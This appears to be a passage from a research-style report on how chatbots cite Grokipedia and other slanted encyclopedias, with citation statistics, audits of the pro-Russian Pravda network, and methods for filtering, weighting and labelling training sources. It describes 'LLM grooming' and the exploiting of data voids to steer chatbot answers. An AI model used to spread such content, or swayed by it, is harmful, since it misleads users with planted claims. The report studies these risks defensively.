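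The form of an encyclopedia article also helps it match searches. The title names the subject, the first sentence defines it, and the rest covers many separate facts. Grokipedia's articles averaged 3,942 words in Law's sample, 13% more than Wikipedia's, so they offer slightly more passages to match. Adair found that Grok was good at finding details in little-known parts of the web, so Grokipedia may cover points that Wikipedia omits.

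### The first tests and counts

In January 2026, *The Guardian* asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions, and ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. It cited Grokipedia in answers about subjects such as Iran's political institutions, the Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of influential foundations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. It did not cite Grokipedia on the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

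In one answer, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and repeated discredited claims about Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who gave expert evidence against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel case. In another, it made stronger allegations than Wikipedia does about links between the Iranian state and the telecoms company MTN-Irancell. The Evans answer is the clearer example of harm, because the allegations about MTN-Irancell may be true.

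The reporters chose the questions, and a single answer can contain several citations, so the nine citations do not show how often Grokipedia is cited in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a large set of questions chosen without Grokipedia in mind.

Ahrefs has such a set. Hart reported its counts in The Verge article *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*, a few days after *The Guardian*'s test. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows with its search results.

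| Chatbot or search tool | Answers citing Grokipedia | Prompts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 263,000 | 13.6 million | 1 in 52 |
| Gemini | 8,600 | 9.5 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| Copilot | 7,700 | 14 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| AI Overviews | 567 | 120 million | 1 in 212,000 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 14 million | 1 in 7 million |

English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million of the ChatGPT answers (21%), 11 times as many as Grokipedia. The answers that cited Grokipedia cited about 95,000 different pages, so there were fewer than three such answers for each page. This suggests that ChatGPT used Grokipedia for many subjects, not mainly for a few prominent ones.

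Hart also reported data from Profound, a marketing company that tracks chatbots' citations. Profound found that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, a share that had risen since mid-November. Ahrefs' figure for ChatGPT is 1.9%, roughly 100 to 200 times as high.

Much of the difference comes from the unit. Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted citations, and one answer usually has many citations. If an answer that uses Grokipedia links to it once, then:

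share of citations = share of answers / average citations per answer

PPC Land reports an average of 15.4 sources per ChatGPT answer, based on an index by the marketing software company Semrush. Dividing 1.9% by 15.4 gives about 0.12%, which is still at least six times Profound's figure.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining difference. Ahrefs takes its questions from search data, according to *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)* (Ahrefs, 2026). People often type a name into a search engine to find out who or what it is, and an encyclopedia answers such questions well. Profound has used real conversations in its research, including about 730,000 from American users of ChatGPT in late 2025. People also ask chatbots for advice, product recommendations and help with work, and an encyclopedia is less useful for those requests.

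Estimates for Wikipedia vary even more. PPC Land reported that Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations had reached nearly 13% in 2025. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* found that Wikipedia received only 0.39% of 7.6 billion citations from five AI providers. Limy's data come from 977 accounts on its own tracking service, whose customers probably monitor questions about products more than questions about history. These companies sell data or services to businesses that want chatbots to mention them, and none of their samples represents everything people ask.

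### What has changed since January

Law counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia across several AI products in March 2026. Everything-PR, a public relations news site, repeated the March figures in October.

The March count can't be compared directly with January's 263,000, which covered only ChatGPT. This difference also affects Wikipedia's lead, which appears to have grown from 11 times to 70 times. Most of Wikipedia's citations in the March count came from Google's AI Overviews, which rarely cited Grokipedia, and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Law did not say how many prompts the March count covered, so a rate per answer can't be calculated from it.

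According to Law's March estimates, Wikipedia received 1,615 times as many page views from search as Grokipedia, but only 70 times as many AI citations. People could therefore be much more likely to see Grokipedia's claims in a chatbot's answer than through an ordinary search.

Chatbots have probably cited Grokipedia less since then. Its position in Google rose until January and then dropped sharply, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026). Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, which tracks chatbots' answers, found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began citing it less at about the same time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported a further fall around Google's March update, and a note added in August said the drops were continuing.

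*The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, by the search marketing firm Stan Ventures, used Ahrefs' data to estimate that Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from 1.16 million in February to fewer than 210,000 in April. The number of searches for which Grokipedia ranked in Google's top three fell from 24,074 to 7,081. It still ranked first for some searches, such as "lee duffy", a name people search for about 1,800 times a month.

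The firm's figures for chatbots are doubtful. They show ChatGPT citing Grokipedia at most about 26 times a day, and never after February. At that rate, ChatGPT would have needed almost 28 years to produce the 263,000 answers citing Grokipedia that Ahrefs had already found. The firm's figures also show AI Overviews citing the site more than three weeks before it launched.

Peec AI explains the parallel fall by noting that ChatGPT relies heavily on Google Search and that Google's own AI products cite low-ranked pages less often. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which produces longer reports, uses Bing instead. In *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, the search consultant Lily Ray found the same pattern at 11 other websites between 20 January and 16 February 2026. Their search traffic fell by 26.7% on average and their ChatGPT citations by 27.8%, but their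 Perplexity citations fell by only 2.9%.

This can be true even though Ahrefs found that few cited pages are in Google's top ten, because Ahrefs checked only the results for the user's original wording. When Google demotes a whole site, its pages also fall in the results for the queries that chatbots write themselves.

Grokipedia's first fall began in late January, about three months before its updates stopped, so the lack of updates cannot have caused it, though it may have contributed to later falls. In August the search consultant Glenn Gabe wrote that Grokipedia had "just tanked again in Google", and PPC Land suggested that search engines were ranking it lower because its pages had not changed.

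The halt also left known errors in Grokipedia where chatbots could find them. PPC Land reported that Grok had approved 8,658 corrections but never made them, and had not reviewed thousands more. Nobody appears to have counted how many chatbot answers repeated the outdated text. Nobody appears to have published a count of citations since updates resumed in September either, so it is unclear whether fresh pages have helped Grokipedia regain citations.

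### How the companies replied

OpenAI told The Verge that ChatGPT "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". It said it filters out links associated with severe harms, and that citations let users judge the sources. Perplexity would not discuss Grokipedia but said accuracy was its main advantage in search. Google declined to comment, Anthropic declined to answer on the record, and xAI did not reply.

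Anthropic's silence matters because there is little other information about whether Claude cites Grokipedia. Gizmodo noted social media reports that it had, but none of the companies that gave The Verge figures track Claude's citations.

OpenAI's argument about citations depends on users recognising what kind of site a link leads to. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, suggests that chatbots do little to help them. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reported that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it benefits from showing that users need them, but the omission is easy to check by reading the answers.

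### Whether answers repeat Grokipedia's errors

A citation count does not show how often Grokipedia misleads anyone. That depends on three quantities:

share of answers with a Grokipedia error = *c* × *r* × *e*

Here *c* is the share of answers that cite Grokipedia, *r* is the share of those that take a claim from it, and *e* is the share of those claims that are false. If *c* is 1.9%, as in Ahrefs' ChatGPT data, *r* is 50% and *e* is 5%, then about 0.05% of answers, or one in 2,100, repeat a false claim from Grokipedia. The values of *r* and *e* are only illustrations, because nobody appears to have measured them.

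The order in which chatbots list their sources gives some indirect evidence about *r*. Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that AI Overviews usually list Grokipedia as one of several sources, while ChatGPT often puts it among the first. If the order reflects how much the model used each page, Grokipedia has more influence on ChatGPT's answers than on AI Overviews. But a chatbot may list a page first just because it opened that page first.

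As for *e*, many citations of Grokipedia probably lead to text taken from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* found that more than half of Grokipedia's articles carried Wikipedia's licence, and an answer based on one of them will usually be as accurate as one based on Wikipedia. The risk is greater with pages that Grok rewrote heavily, such as the two articles about Adair.

Political slant may reach answers less often than factual errors do. According to Yu, ChatGPT and AI Overviews mostly use Grokipedia for definitions and other uncontroversial facts. But obscure political subjects, such as a state legislator or a small campaign group, may have few pages about them besides Grokipedia's, so a user who asks for a neutral description could get one that repeats the emphasis of Grok's article.

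When the retrieved pages disagree, the model has to choose between them. Schuster and colleagues compared conflicting sources, but no similar test appears to have included Grokipedia. On an obscure subject, the other retrieved pages may not contradict Grokipedia because they don't mention the disputed point.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by collecting questions to which Grokipedia gives a wrong answer, then asking a chatbot each one with normal search and again with Grokipedia blocked. Any extra errors with normal search would come from retrieving Grokipedia. Researchers would need to repeat each question many times, because a chatbot's searches and wording change from one attempt to the next.

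### The Pravda network

Researchers have done more tests of this kind on the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect their operators of "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text to influence language models.

In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers. In 56 answers, or 12%, they linked to the network's articles.

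Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates later that year in a study of four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found false claims in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. Some of the answers that referred to those sites warned the user about the claim.

The two studies' figures are much closer for links (12% and 8%) than for repeated falsehoods (33% and 5%). The prompts may explain this. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim or asked for help spreading it, and a chatbot can go along with such a prompt without having found a Pravda page. NewsGuard's 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods in answer to ordinary questions. The studies also tested different chatbots several months apart.

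Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because of "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. On this account, the network's huge output makes it likely that a Pravda page will exist on a subject nobody else has covered, but it does not make chatbots give Pravda pages more weight.

If flooding the web made chatbots favour a publisher in general, they should cite it even on subjects with plenty of good sources. If data voids are the cause, the citations should cluster on narrow questions. *The Guardian*'s test of ChatGPT was too small to settle the matter, but it fits the data-void explanation, since the Grokipedia citations appeared in answers about Iranian foundations and not in those about HIV/AIDS or the Capitol attack.

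Even if data voids explain why chatbots cite Grokipedia, the citations can still do harm. Someone who asks about a little-known historian is less likely to notice an error than someone who asks about a famous event, and has fewer other pages to check it against. A publisher can also exploit data voids deliberately by writing about thousands of neglected subjects. Grokipedia covers such subjects simply because Grok can write millions of articles cheaply, but a search engine treats pages the same way whatever the publisher's motive.

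## Removing sources from training data

When a search company demotes Grokipedia, chatbots that rely on the company's results soon cite the site less. Keeping an encyclopedia's text out of a model's training takes more planning, because the developer has to remove it before training starts. Developers can block the whole site, drop sites that experts rate poorly, or judge pages and claims one at a time. Each method discards some accurate text, lets some slanted text through, or both.

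### Blocking and scoring sites

Blocking a site requires only a list of web addresses. Filtering software discards every page whose address is on the list, as FineWeb's already does with adult sites.

Blocking a fork discards nearly all harmless pages. Ruwiki's editors had made political changes to about 0.7% of its articles in 2023, so a developer who blocked the site would have lost about 140 other articles for each one they had changed. This would hardly matter in a corpus that included the Russian Wikipedia, because most of those articles were copied from it. Blocking Baidu Baike would be a much greater loss, because it is not a fork and no open Chinese encyclopedia of similar size could replace it.

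A site block also misses copies on other sites. For example, blocking known government and news sites would have removed only a small part of the text that Waight and colleagues matched with Chinese state media. Encyclopedia text may spread less widely, but Hugging Face hosts a complete copy of Grokipedia's first version. A developer could search the corpus for passages from the blocked site and remove them. If the site is a fork of Wikipedia, the developer would have to search only for passages the fork's editors changed, to avoid removing Wikipedia's text as well.

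Developers can use experts' ratings instead of making their own list, and block every site that scores below a chosen cut-off. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) combined several sets of ratings into one score for each of 11,520 sites. Few raters cover every site, so the researchers first estimated the missing ratings. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that best captures the differences between sites. *What did Elon change?* used the resulting scores to grade the two encyclopedias' citations.

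Larger sets of credibility ratings now exist. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* covers 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. NewsGuard says in *News Reliability Ratings* that it scores more than 35,000 news sources from 0 to 100 and that its users include AI companies.

Even so, these sets cover very little of the web. C4 alone has pages from 15.7 million domains, over 1,300 times as many as Lin and colleagues scored. The raters also mostly assess news publishers, so a new encyclopedia may have no score. A developer could exclude it by discarding all unrated sites, but would then lose most of the web.

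Another option is to judge each encyclopedia article by the sites it cites. DiResta reports that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cite at least one site that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". But a filter that discarded every such article would also remove 53% of Wikipedia's articles on those topics. A filter that discarded only articles citing blacklisted sites would remove just 2% of Wikipedia's, but it would keep more than three quarters of Grokipedia's.

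### Classifying pages and claims

A page classifier scores the text itself, so it can also catch copies on other sites. To train one, developers need many examples of good and bad pages, and labelling them by hand is slow.

In *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025) avoided hand labelling by giving each article its website's score. They collected 1.4 million English news articles from 579 of the sites that Lin and colleagues had scored. They counted articles from sites above the median score of 0.83 as high quality and the rest as low quality. Their best model read up to 256 tokens of each article and labelled 87.4% of articles correctly.

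The model learned which articles resemble those on highly rated sites. McElroy and colleagues say it does not check whether an article is accurate. They appear to have tested it on articles from the same sites as its training examples, so it may also be recognising particular outlets. It would probably make more mistakes on an encyclopedia, whose articles don't read like news.

A claim filter would be more precise. It would split an article into separate statements, check each one against other sources, and delete any that failed. In Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist, for example, it could remove the false statement about her father's death and keep the rest. No one appears to have published such a filter for a whole pretraining corpus. Garrod and colleagues' accuracy classifier comes closest, but it scores whole excerpts without checking them against other sources.

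Small error rates add up in long articles. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, and an article makes 100 claims, all of them true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter rejects at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A developer who discarded every article with a rejected claim would lose 63% of such articles. Deleting only the rejected claims would keep the articles but leave gaps in the text.

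Claim filters also can't detect omissions, such as the missing reason for the sanctions in Ruwiki's article on Vladimir Samokish.

### A site with 10% slanted articles

Suppose an encyclopedia has 90,000 harmless articles and 10,000 slanted ones, and other websites have 1,000 copies of the slanted ones. The third row of the table shows the results a page classifier would give if it misclassified 13% of each kind of article, about the rate that McElroy and colleagues found. The last row shows a weaker classifier that misses half the slanted articles.

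| Method | Slanted articles kept | Harmless articles lost | Slanted copies kept on other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Site block | 0 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| Page classifier, 13% errors | 1,300 | 11,700 | 130 |
| Page classifier that misses half | 5,000 | 11,700 | 500 |

The better classifier reduces the slanted share of the site's remaining articles from 10% to 1.6%. But more than half of the articles it removes are harmless, because the site has nine times as many harmless articles as slanted ones. In general:

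slanted share of removed pages = *s* × *d* / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

Here *s* is the share of pages that are slanted, *d* is the share of slanted pages that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless pages that it removes. For this site, the result is 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.117), or 43%.

To catch the copies on other sites, the developer has to run the classifier on the whole corpus, where slanted pages are much rarer. If one page in 1,000 is slanted, the classifier will remove 13% of the corpus, and only about one in 150 of the removed pages will be slanted. Classifiers with error rates this high are therefore practical only on sites that a developer already suspects.

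Whether to block a whole site or filter its pages with a classifier depends on whether its harmless articles are available elsewhere. Blocking a Wikipedia fork removes little useful text if the corpus already has Wikipedia. For Baidu Baike, a page classifier would preserve far more useful text than blocking the site. Grokipedia falls between the two, because many of its pages are close to Wikipedia's but others have details that Wikipedia lacks.

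### Who decides which sources are reliable

All these methods depend on someone's judgement of what counts as slanted or unreliable. Supporters of professional ratings argue that trained people who apply the same written criteria to every site will judge more consistently than a developer's own staff. NewsGuard, which sells such ratings, says its analysts are trained journalists, that each rating goes through several layers of review, and that its investors and managers come from across the political spectrum. One of its founders, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*.

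Wikipedia's source list has a different justification, because editors debate each site in public, under written rules, and anyone can join in. DiResta defends this process as slow and imperfect but accountable. The list is also less strict than a training filter would be, because it advises editors, who can still allow a "generally unreliable" site where it suits the purpose. According to *What did Elon change?*, almost 22% of the Wikipedia articles it examined cite at least one such site. A developer who used the list as a blocklist would exclude these sites automatically.

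Larry Sanger argues that the list is partisan. He says Wikipedia has a "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive) worldview. In his view, political bias explains why its editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*. He wants Wikipedia to abolish what he calls "source blacklists" and to allow parallel articles that openly take different viewpoints. Other conservatives have called for an end to these lists.

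In June 2026 Wikipedia barred Sanger after he tried to start a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity". Britta Gustafson, an editor since the site's first months, defended the decision on the technology blog Techdirt. She wrote that the proposal was allowed, but that the way Sanger promoted it broke the rules on fair discussion. She acknowledged that many of the moderately controversial articles she edits have "glaring gaps" in neutrality and verifiability.

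Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally agreed on which news sites were better than others. This is good evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary, because raters with different politics should often disagree if their ratings mainly reflect their politics. It does not fully answer Sanger, because raters who share an outlook could agree and still be biased.

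Raters who agree on how to rank sites may still disagree on where to set the cut-off for removal. Two raters could rank ten sites identically, yet one might block the bottom three and the other the bottom six. If the middle of the ranking contained mostly conservative sites, that choice would change the political balance of the corpus even if every rating were fair.

Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) proposed also measuring the political diversity of a site's audience, which does not require a panel. A site with both left-wing and right-wing readers would score higher than one with readers from only one side. Conservatives might accept this more easily, but a false story can be popular with both sides. The researchers also used experts' ratings to show that their measure was useful, so it does not avoid the dispute entirely. The measure would be hard to apply to Conservapedia or Infogalactic,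 which have few readers.

A developer who uses no ratings and filters nothing still gets a corpus with a skewed selection of news, because news sites block crawlers unevenly, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found.

### Government demands for neutrality

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on language models that the US government buys. It appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order limits agencies to models that meet two principles:

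- "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its only example of an ideological dogma. It does not regulate what private customers buy. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

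In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt.

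Under the guidance, agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for more, including:

- steps in training that affect how factual the answers are
- results of bias tests, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics
- changes made to comply with another government's rules
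- features that show where an answer's information came from

A question about foreign rules could reveal that a developer had adjusted a model to comply with Chinese law, but it might not reveal that the model had been trained on Baidu Baike, whose text already reflects that law.

Neither the order nor the guidance names any approved or banned source, so a vendor may train on Wikipedia, Grokipedia, both or neither. It is less clear whether a vendor could remove sites that NewsGuard rates poorly. Critics could call that an intentional partisan judgement, and the vendor could reply that it was seeking accuracy. Disclosing the filter would help the vendor, because the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about such judgements.

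Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for training data, because outsiders usually cannot check what a company removed.

Some members of Congress have pressured Wikipedia directly. In August 2025 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chairs one of its subcommittees, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation demanding information. DiResta says they and Senator Ted Cruz sought the names of volunteer arbitrators and attacked the site's rules on sources. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argued that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions.

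The demands that DiResta describes concern how Wikipedia is run, not whether AI companies may train on it, but they could still affect models. If Wikipedia's editors relaxed their rules on sources, the changed articles would reach every developer who trains on Wikipedia, including those who had excluded all rival encyclopedias.

### What removal costs

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To see what each type of source contributed, they removed one type at a time from the Pile and tested the models on 27 sets of questions.

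Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, lowered the average score by 0.3%, while removing Common Crawl's pages, 27% of the data, lowered it by 4.8%. The researchers trained one model for each removal, so the small differences could be due to chance. Still, an alternative encyclopedia would usually make up far less than 2% of a corpus, so removing it is unlikely to harm a model's general ability.

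Longpre and colleagues also tested filters for toxic text, meaning obscene, insulting or threatening text. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4. The resulting model produced less toxic text but was worse at recognising it, and its average score on general questions fell by 2.7%. The loss of so much data may explain part of that fall. A filter for text quality that removed 9% of C4 raised the average by 2.5%, so the effect depends on what a filter removes as well as how much. None of these tests measured political slant.

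Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic training text can even be useful. They trained models with about one billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, in amounts from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from a pattern linked to toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

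| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Post-training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. The researchers' explanation is that training on more toxic text gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. However, steered models became more toxic again when 4chan supplied more than 10% of the text, and strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

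Slanted encyclopedias are unlikely to help in the same way. The smallest amount of 4chan text that Li and colleagues added was 5%, more than 80 times the share of documents that Grokipedia might supply in a corpus like Dolma 3. Steering also requires examples that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. People disagree much more about which political articles are slanted, so a developer would first have to settle who should judge.

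Filtering worked better in an experiment on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model compile a list of specialist terms, and software flagged every document with at least two of them. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

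The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored no better than chance on one of two tests of the removed knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The models also relearned little of the material when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of it.

Filtering with a word list works for this kind of biology because the terms rarely appear elsewhere, but slanted and neutral articles about a war use mostly the same words. Even the Russian government's phrase "special military operation" appears in articles that criticise it, so a filter based on the phrase would remove those articles as well as the ones that adopt it.

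O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or following a set of principles. By that reasoning, a developer could probably keep a model from learning one of Grokipedia's false biographical details by removing the few pages that contain it. A political leaning is more like a general tendency. A model can pick one up from millions of news stories, forum posts and books, so removing one encyclopedia would change the model's leaning very little.

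Filtering also gives little protection when a model reads the missing information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 biology questions based on research paper abstracts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Similarly, a chatbot whose developer removed Grokipedia from the training data could still repeat a claim from a Grokipedia page it found through web search.

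### Whether a model must know a claim to rebut it

One argument for keeping slanted text is that a model can't explain or rebut a claim that was missing from its training data. A student who asks why some Christians reject evolution needs an accurate account of their reasons, and a model trained only on biology textbooks might give a poor one. The toxicity experiments partly support this argument. Models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising it, and in Li and colleagues' experiments they were also harder to correct.

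Blocking a site removes only one source of a claim. Wikipedia has long articles on creationism, RationalWiki's volunteers wrote theirs to rebut it, and believers explain their views on many other sites. Without Conservapedia, the training data would still contain the main arguments many times. The case for keeping slanted text is much stronger when the alternative is a filter that removes every page on a subject, or every page that states a disputed claim, because such a filter also removes the rebuttals.

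The argument is also weaker for isolated errors. A model gains nothing from learning a false date for the death of Feist's father. If a user mentions the date, the chatbot can search for a reliable source. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it could use what it found even if its training data didn't cover the subject.

The effect of removing a source is harder to judge when few outsiders have described the beliefs it covers. If a small movement's own encyclopedia is almost the only account of its views, removing it could leave a model unable to explain them, or able to repeat only what opponents have written. Researchers could test this by training two models, one with the encyclopedia and one without, and asking members of the movement whether each model described their views fairly. They could then ask independent experts to grade the models' rebuttals of those views. No one appears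 to have published such a test for any alternative encyclopedia.

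## Weighting and labelling text by its source

Blocking a site discards its harmless articles along with its slanted ones. Source weighting and labelling both keep the text. Weighting makes some sites count for more than others, and labelling shows the model which site each text came from. Search software can also use both methods.

### Source weights

In ordinary pretraining, the program adjusts the model to reduce its average penalty over the whole corpus. With source weights, it reduces this sum over all the sources instead:

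total penalty = Σ *w* × *L*

Here *L* is the average penalty on text from one source, and *w* is that source's weight. The weights add up to 1. Without adjustment, a source's weight is its share of the tokens. Raising the weight makes the model fit that source's text more closely and the other sources' text less closely, and lowering it does the opposite. A weight of zero has the same effect as removing the source.

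Developers usually weight text by showing the model some documents more often than others. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that training used the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. A Wikipedia article therefore had nearly eight times the weight of a page from Common Crawl, and any Conservapedia articles in the crawl had the same lower weight as its other pages.

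Weights matter most where sources disagree. In the earlier example of the lake Zburevsky Kut, two of the five pages about it came from Ruwiki and put it in Russia. If each Ruwiki page has a tenth of the weight of the others, Ruwiki's share of the text about the lake falls from 40% to 6%:

(2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 1) = 0.06

Weighting reduces Ruwiki's influence much less if Ruwiki has the only pages about the lake. Those pages then make up 100% of the training text about the lake at any weight above zero, and a low weight only makes the model less likely to retain their content.

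Someone still has to choose the weights, so the dispute over who rates sources applies here too. But a mistake does less harm than it would with blocking, because a good encyclopedia given half its proper weight is still in the corpus.

### Why copies should count once

If five encyclopedias give the same date for a battle, they look like five witnesses. If four of them copied the date from the fifth, there is only one. Statisticians have a formula for cases in between:

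effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of sources and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make the same ones. The formula gives the smaller number of independent measurements whose average would be as accurate as the average of *n* measurements with correlated errors. For five encyclopedias with a correlation of 0.9, the result is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1.

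Even a hundred encyclopedias with the same correlation count as only about 1.1 independent sources. A developer could apply the formula by dividing each of the five encyclopedias' weights by 4.6, so that together they count as about 1.1 sources.

The figure of 0.9 is an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured the correlation between real encyclopedias. The correlation would also vary within a site. Ruwiki's exact copies of Wikipedia articles add no evidence. Its location for the lake Zburevsky Kut did not come from Wikipedia, but it follows the Russian government's position, as do many other Russian sites, so together they are close to a single source on that question. The same discount has to apply to every site that copied Wikipedia's location for the lake.

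Even articles with no wording in common may share errors if they rely on the same sources. *What did Elon change?* found that 57 of the 100 websites Grokipedia cites most are also among Wikipedia's top 100. When Grokipedia cites a conversation with Grok, the article and its source come from the same model.

The formula can keep copies from outweighing other sources, but it does not identify which source is right, because a source can be independent and still inaccurate. An encyclopedia whose editors invented everything, for example, would be fully independent of Wikipedia.

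### Tracing where a text came from

To discount copies, a developer first has to find them. The quickest method is to look for a licence notice. *What did Elon change?* searched the foot of each Grokipedia page for the exact sentence crediting Wikipedia and found it on 496,058 pages. But this method misses copies without the notice, such as Grokipedia's article on the Mejia power station, and it fails if data cleaning has stripped the notice. Grokipedia's references are little help in finding these copies, since only 445 of them, about one in 100,000, link to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

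Edit histories are more precise, and researchers have already used them to find what Ruwiki's editors changed. Grokipedia's public log of changes covers only the pages with the licence notice.

For the remaining pages, developers have to match the text itself, either with MinHash or by searching for long identical passages. Comparing passages works better than comparing whole articles. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's text was most similar to Wikipedia's in the introduction and became less similar further down, so a single score for the whole article could miss a copied introduction.

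Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying. Two writers can easily choose the same words for a power station's location, but they are unlikely to write "Commissioned on 1996" independently. Scholars use the same reasoning to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from.

When text on another site matches Wikipedia, the developer needs dates from Wikipedia's page history and from archived copies of the other site to tell who copied whom. Paraphrases are harder to trace, because two articles with the same facts in the same order may instead share a source.

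Each passage should have a record of whether the site copied it, changed it or wrote it from scratch. A developer can then give a low weight to Ruwiki's altered sentence about a lake without changing the weight of the rest of the article.

### Site addresses as labels

A label is a short piece of text placed before a document, usually the web address of the document's source. The training program penalizes the model only for errors in predicting the document, so the model can use the label as a clue without learning to write it. Ideally, the model learns that text after "conservapedia.com" tends to reject evolution and text after "wikipedia.org" does not.

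One possible benefit of labelling text by its source is that useful facts stand out from junk. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. One eighth of the text was useful, with each person's details appearing 100 times. The rest was junk about 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

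With 100 repetitions of each useful biography, junk text in the training data reduced the amount of useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the loss was only a factor of two, even though the training data didn't explain that the token marked useful text. With the token and 300 repetitions, models trained with junk stored as much as models trained on 100 repetitions without it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph.

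But the junk did not contradict the useful text, whereas a slanted encyclopedia may. The experiment shows that a label can keep junk from crowding out facts, but it did not test whether a label can protect facts from text that contradicts them.

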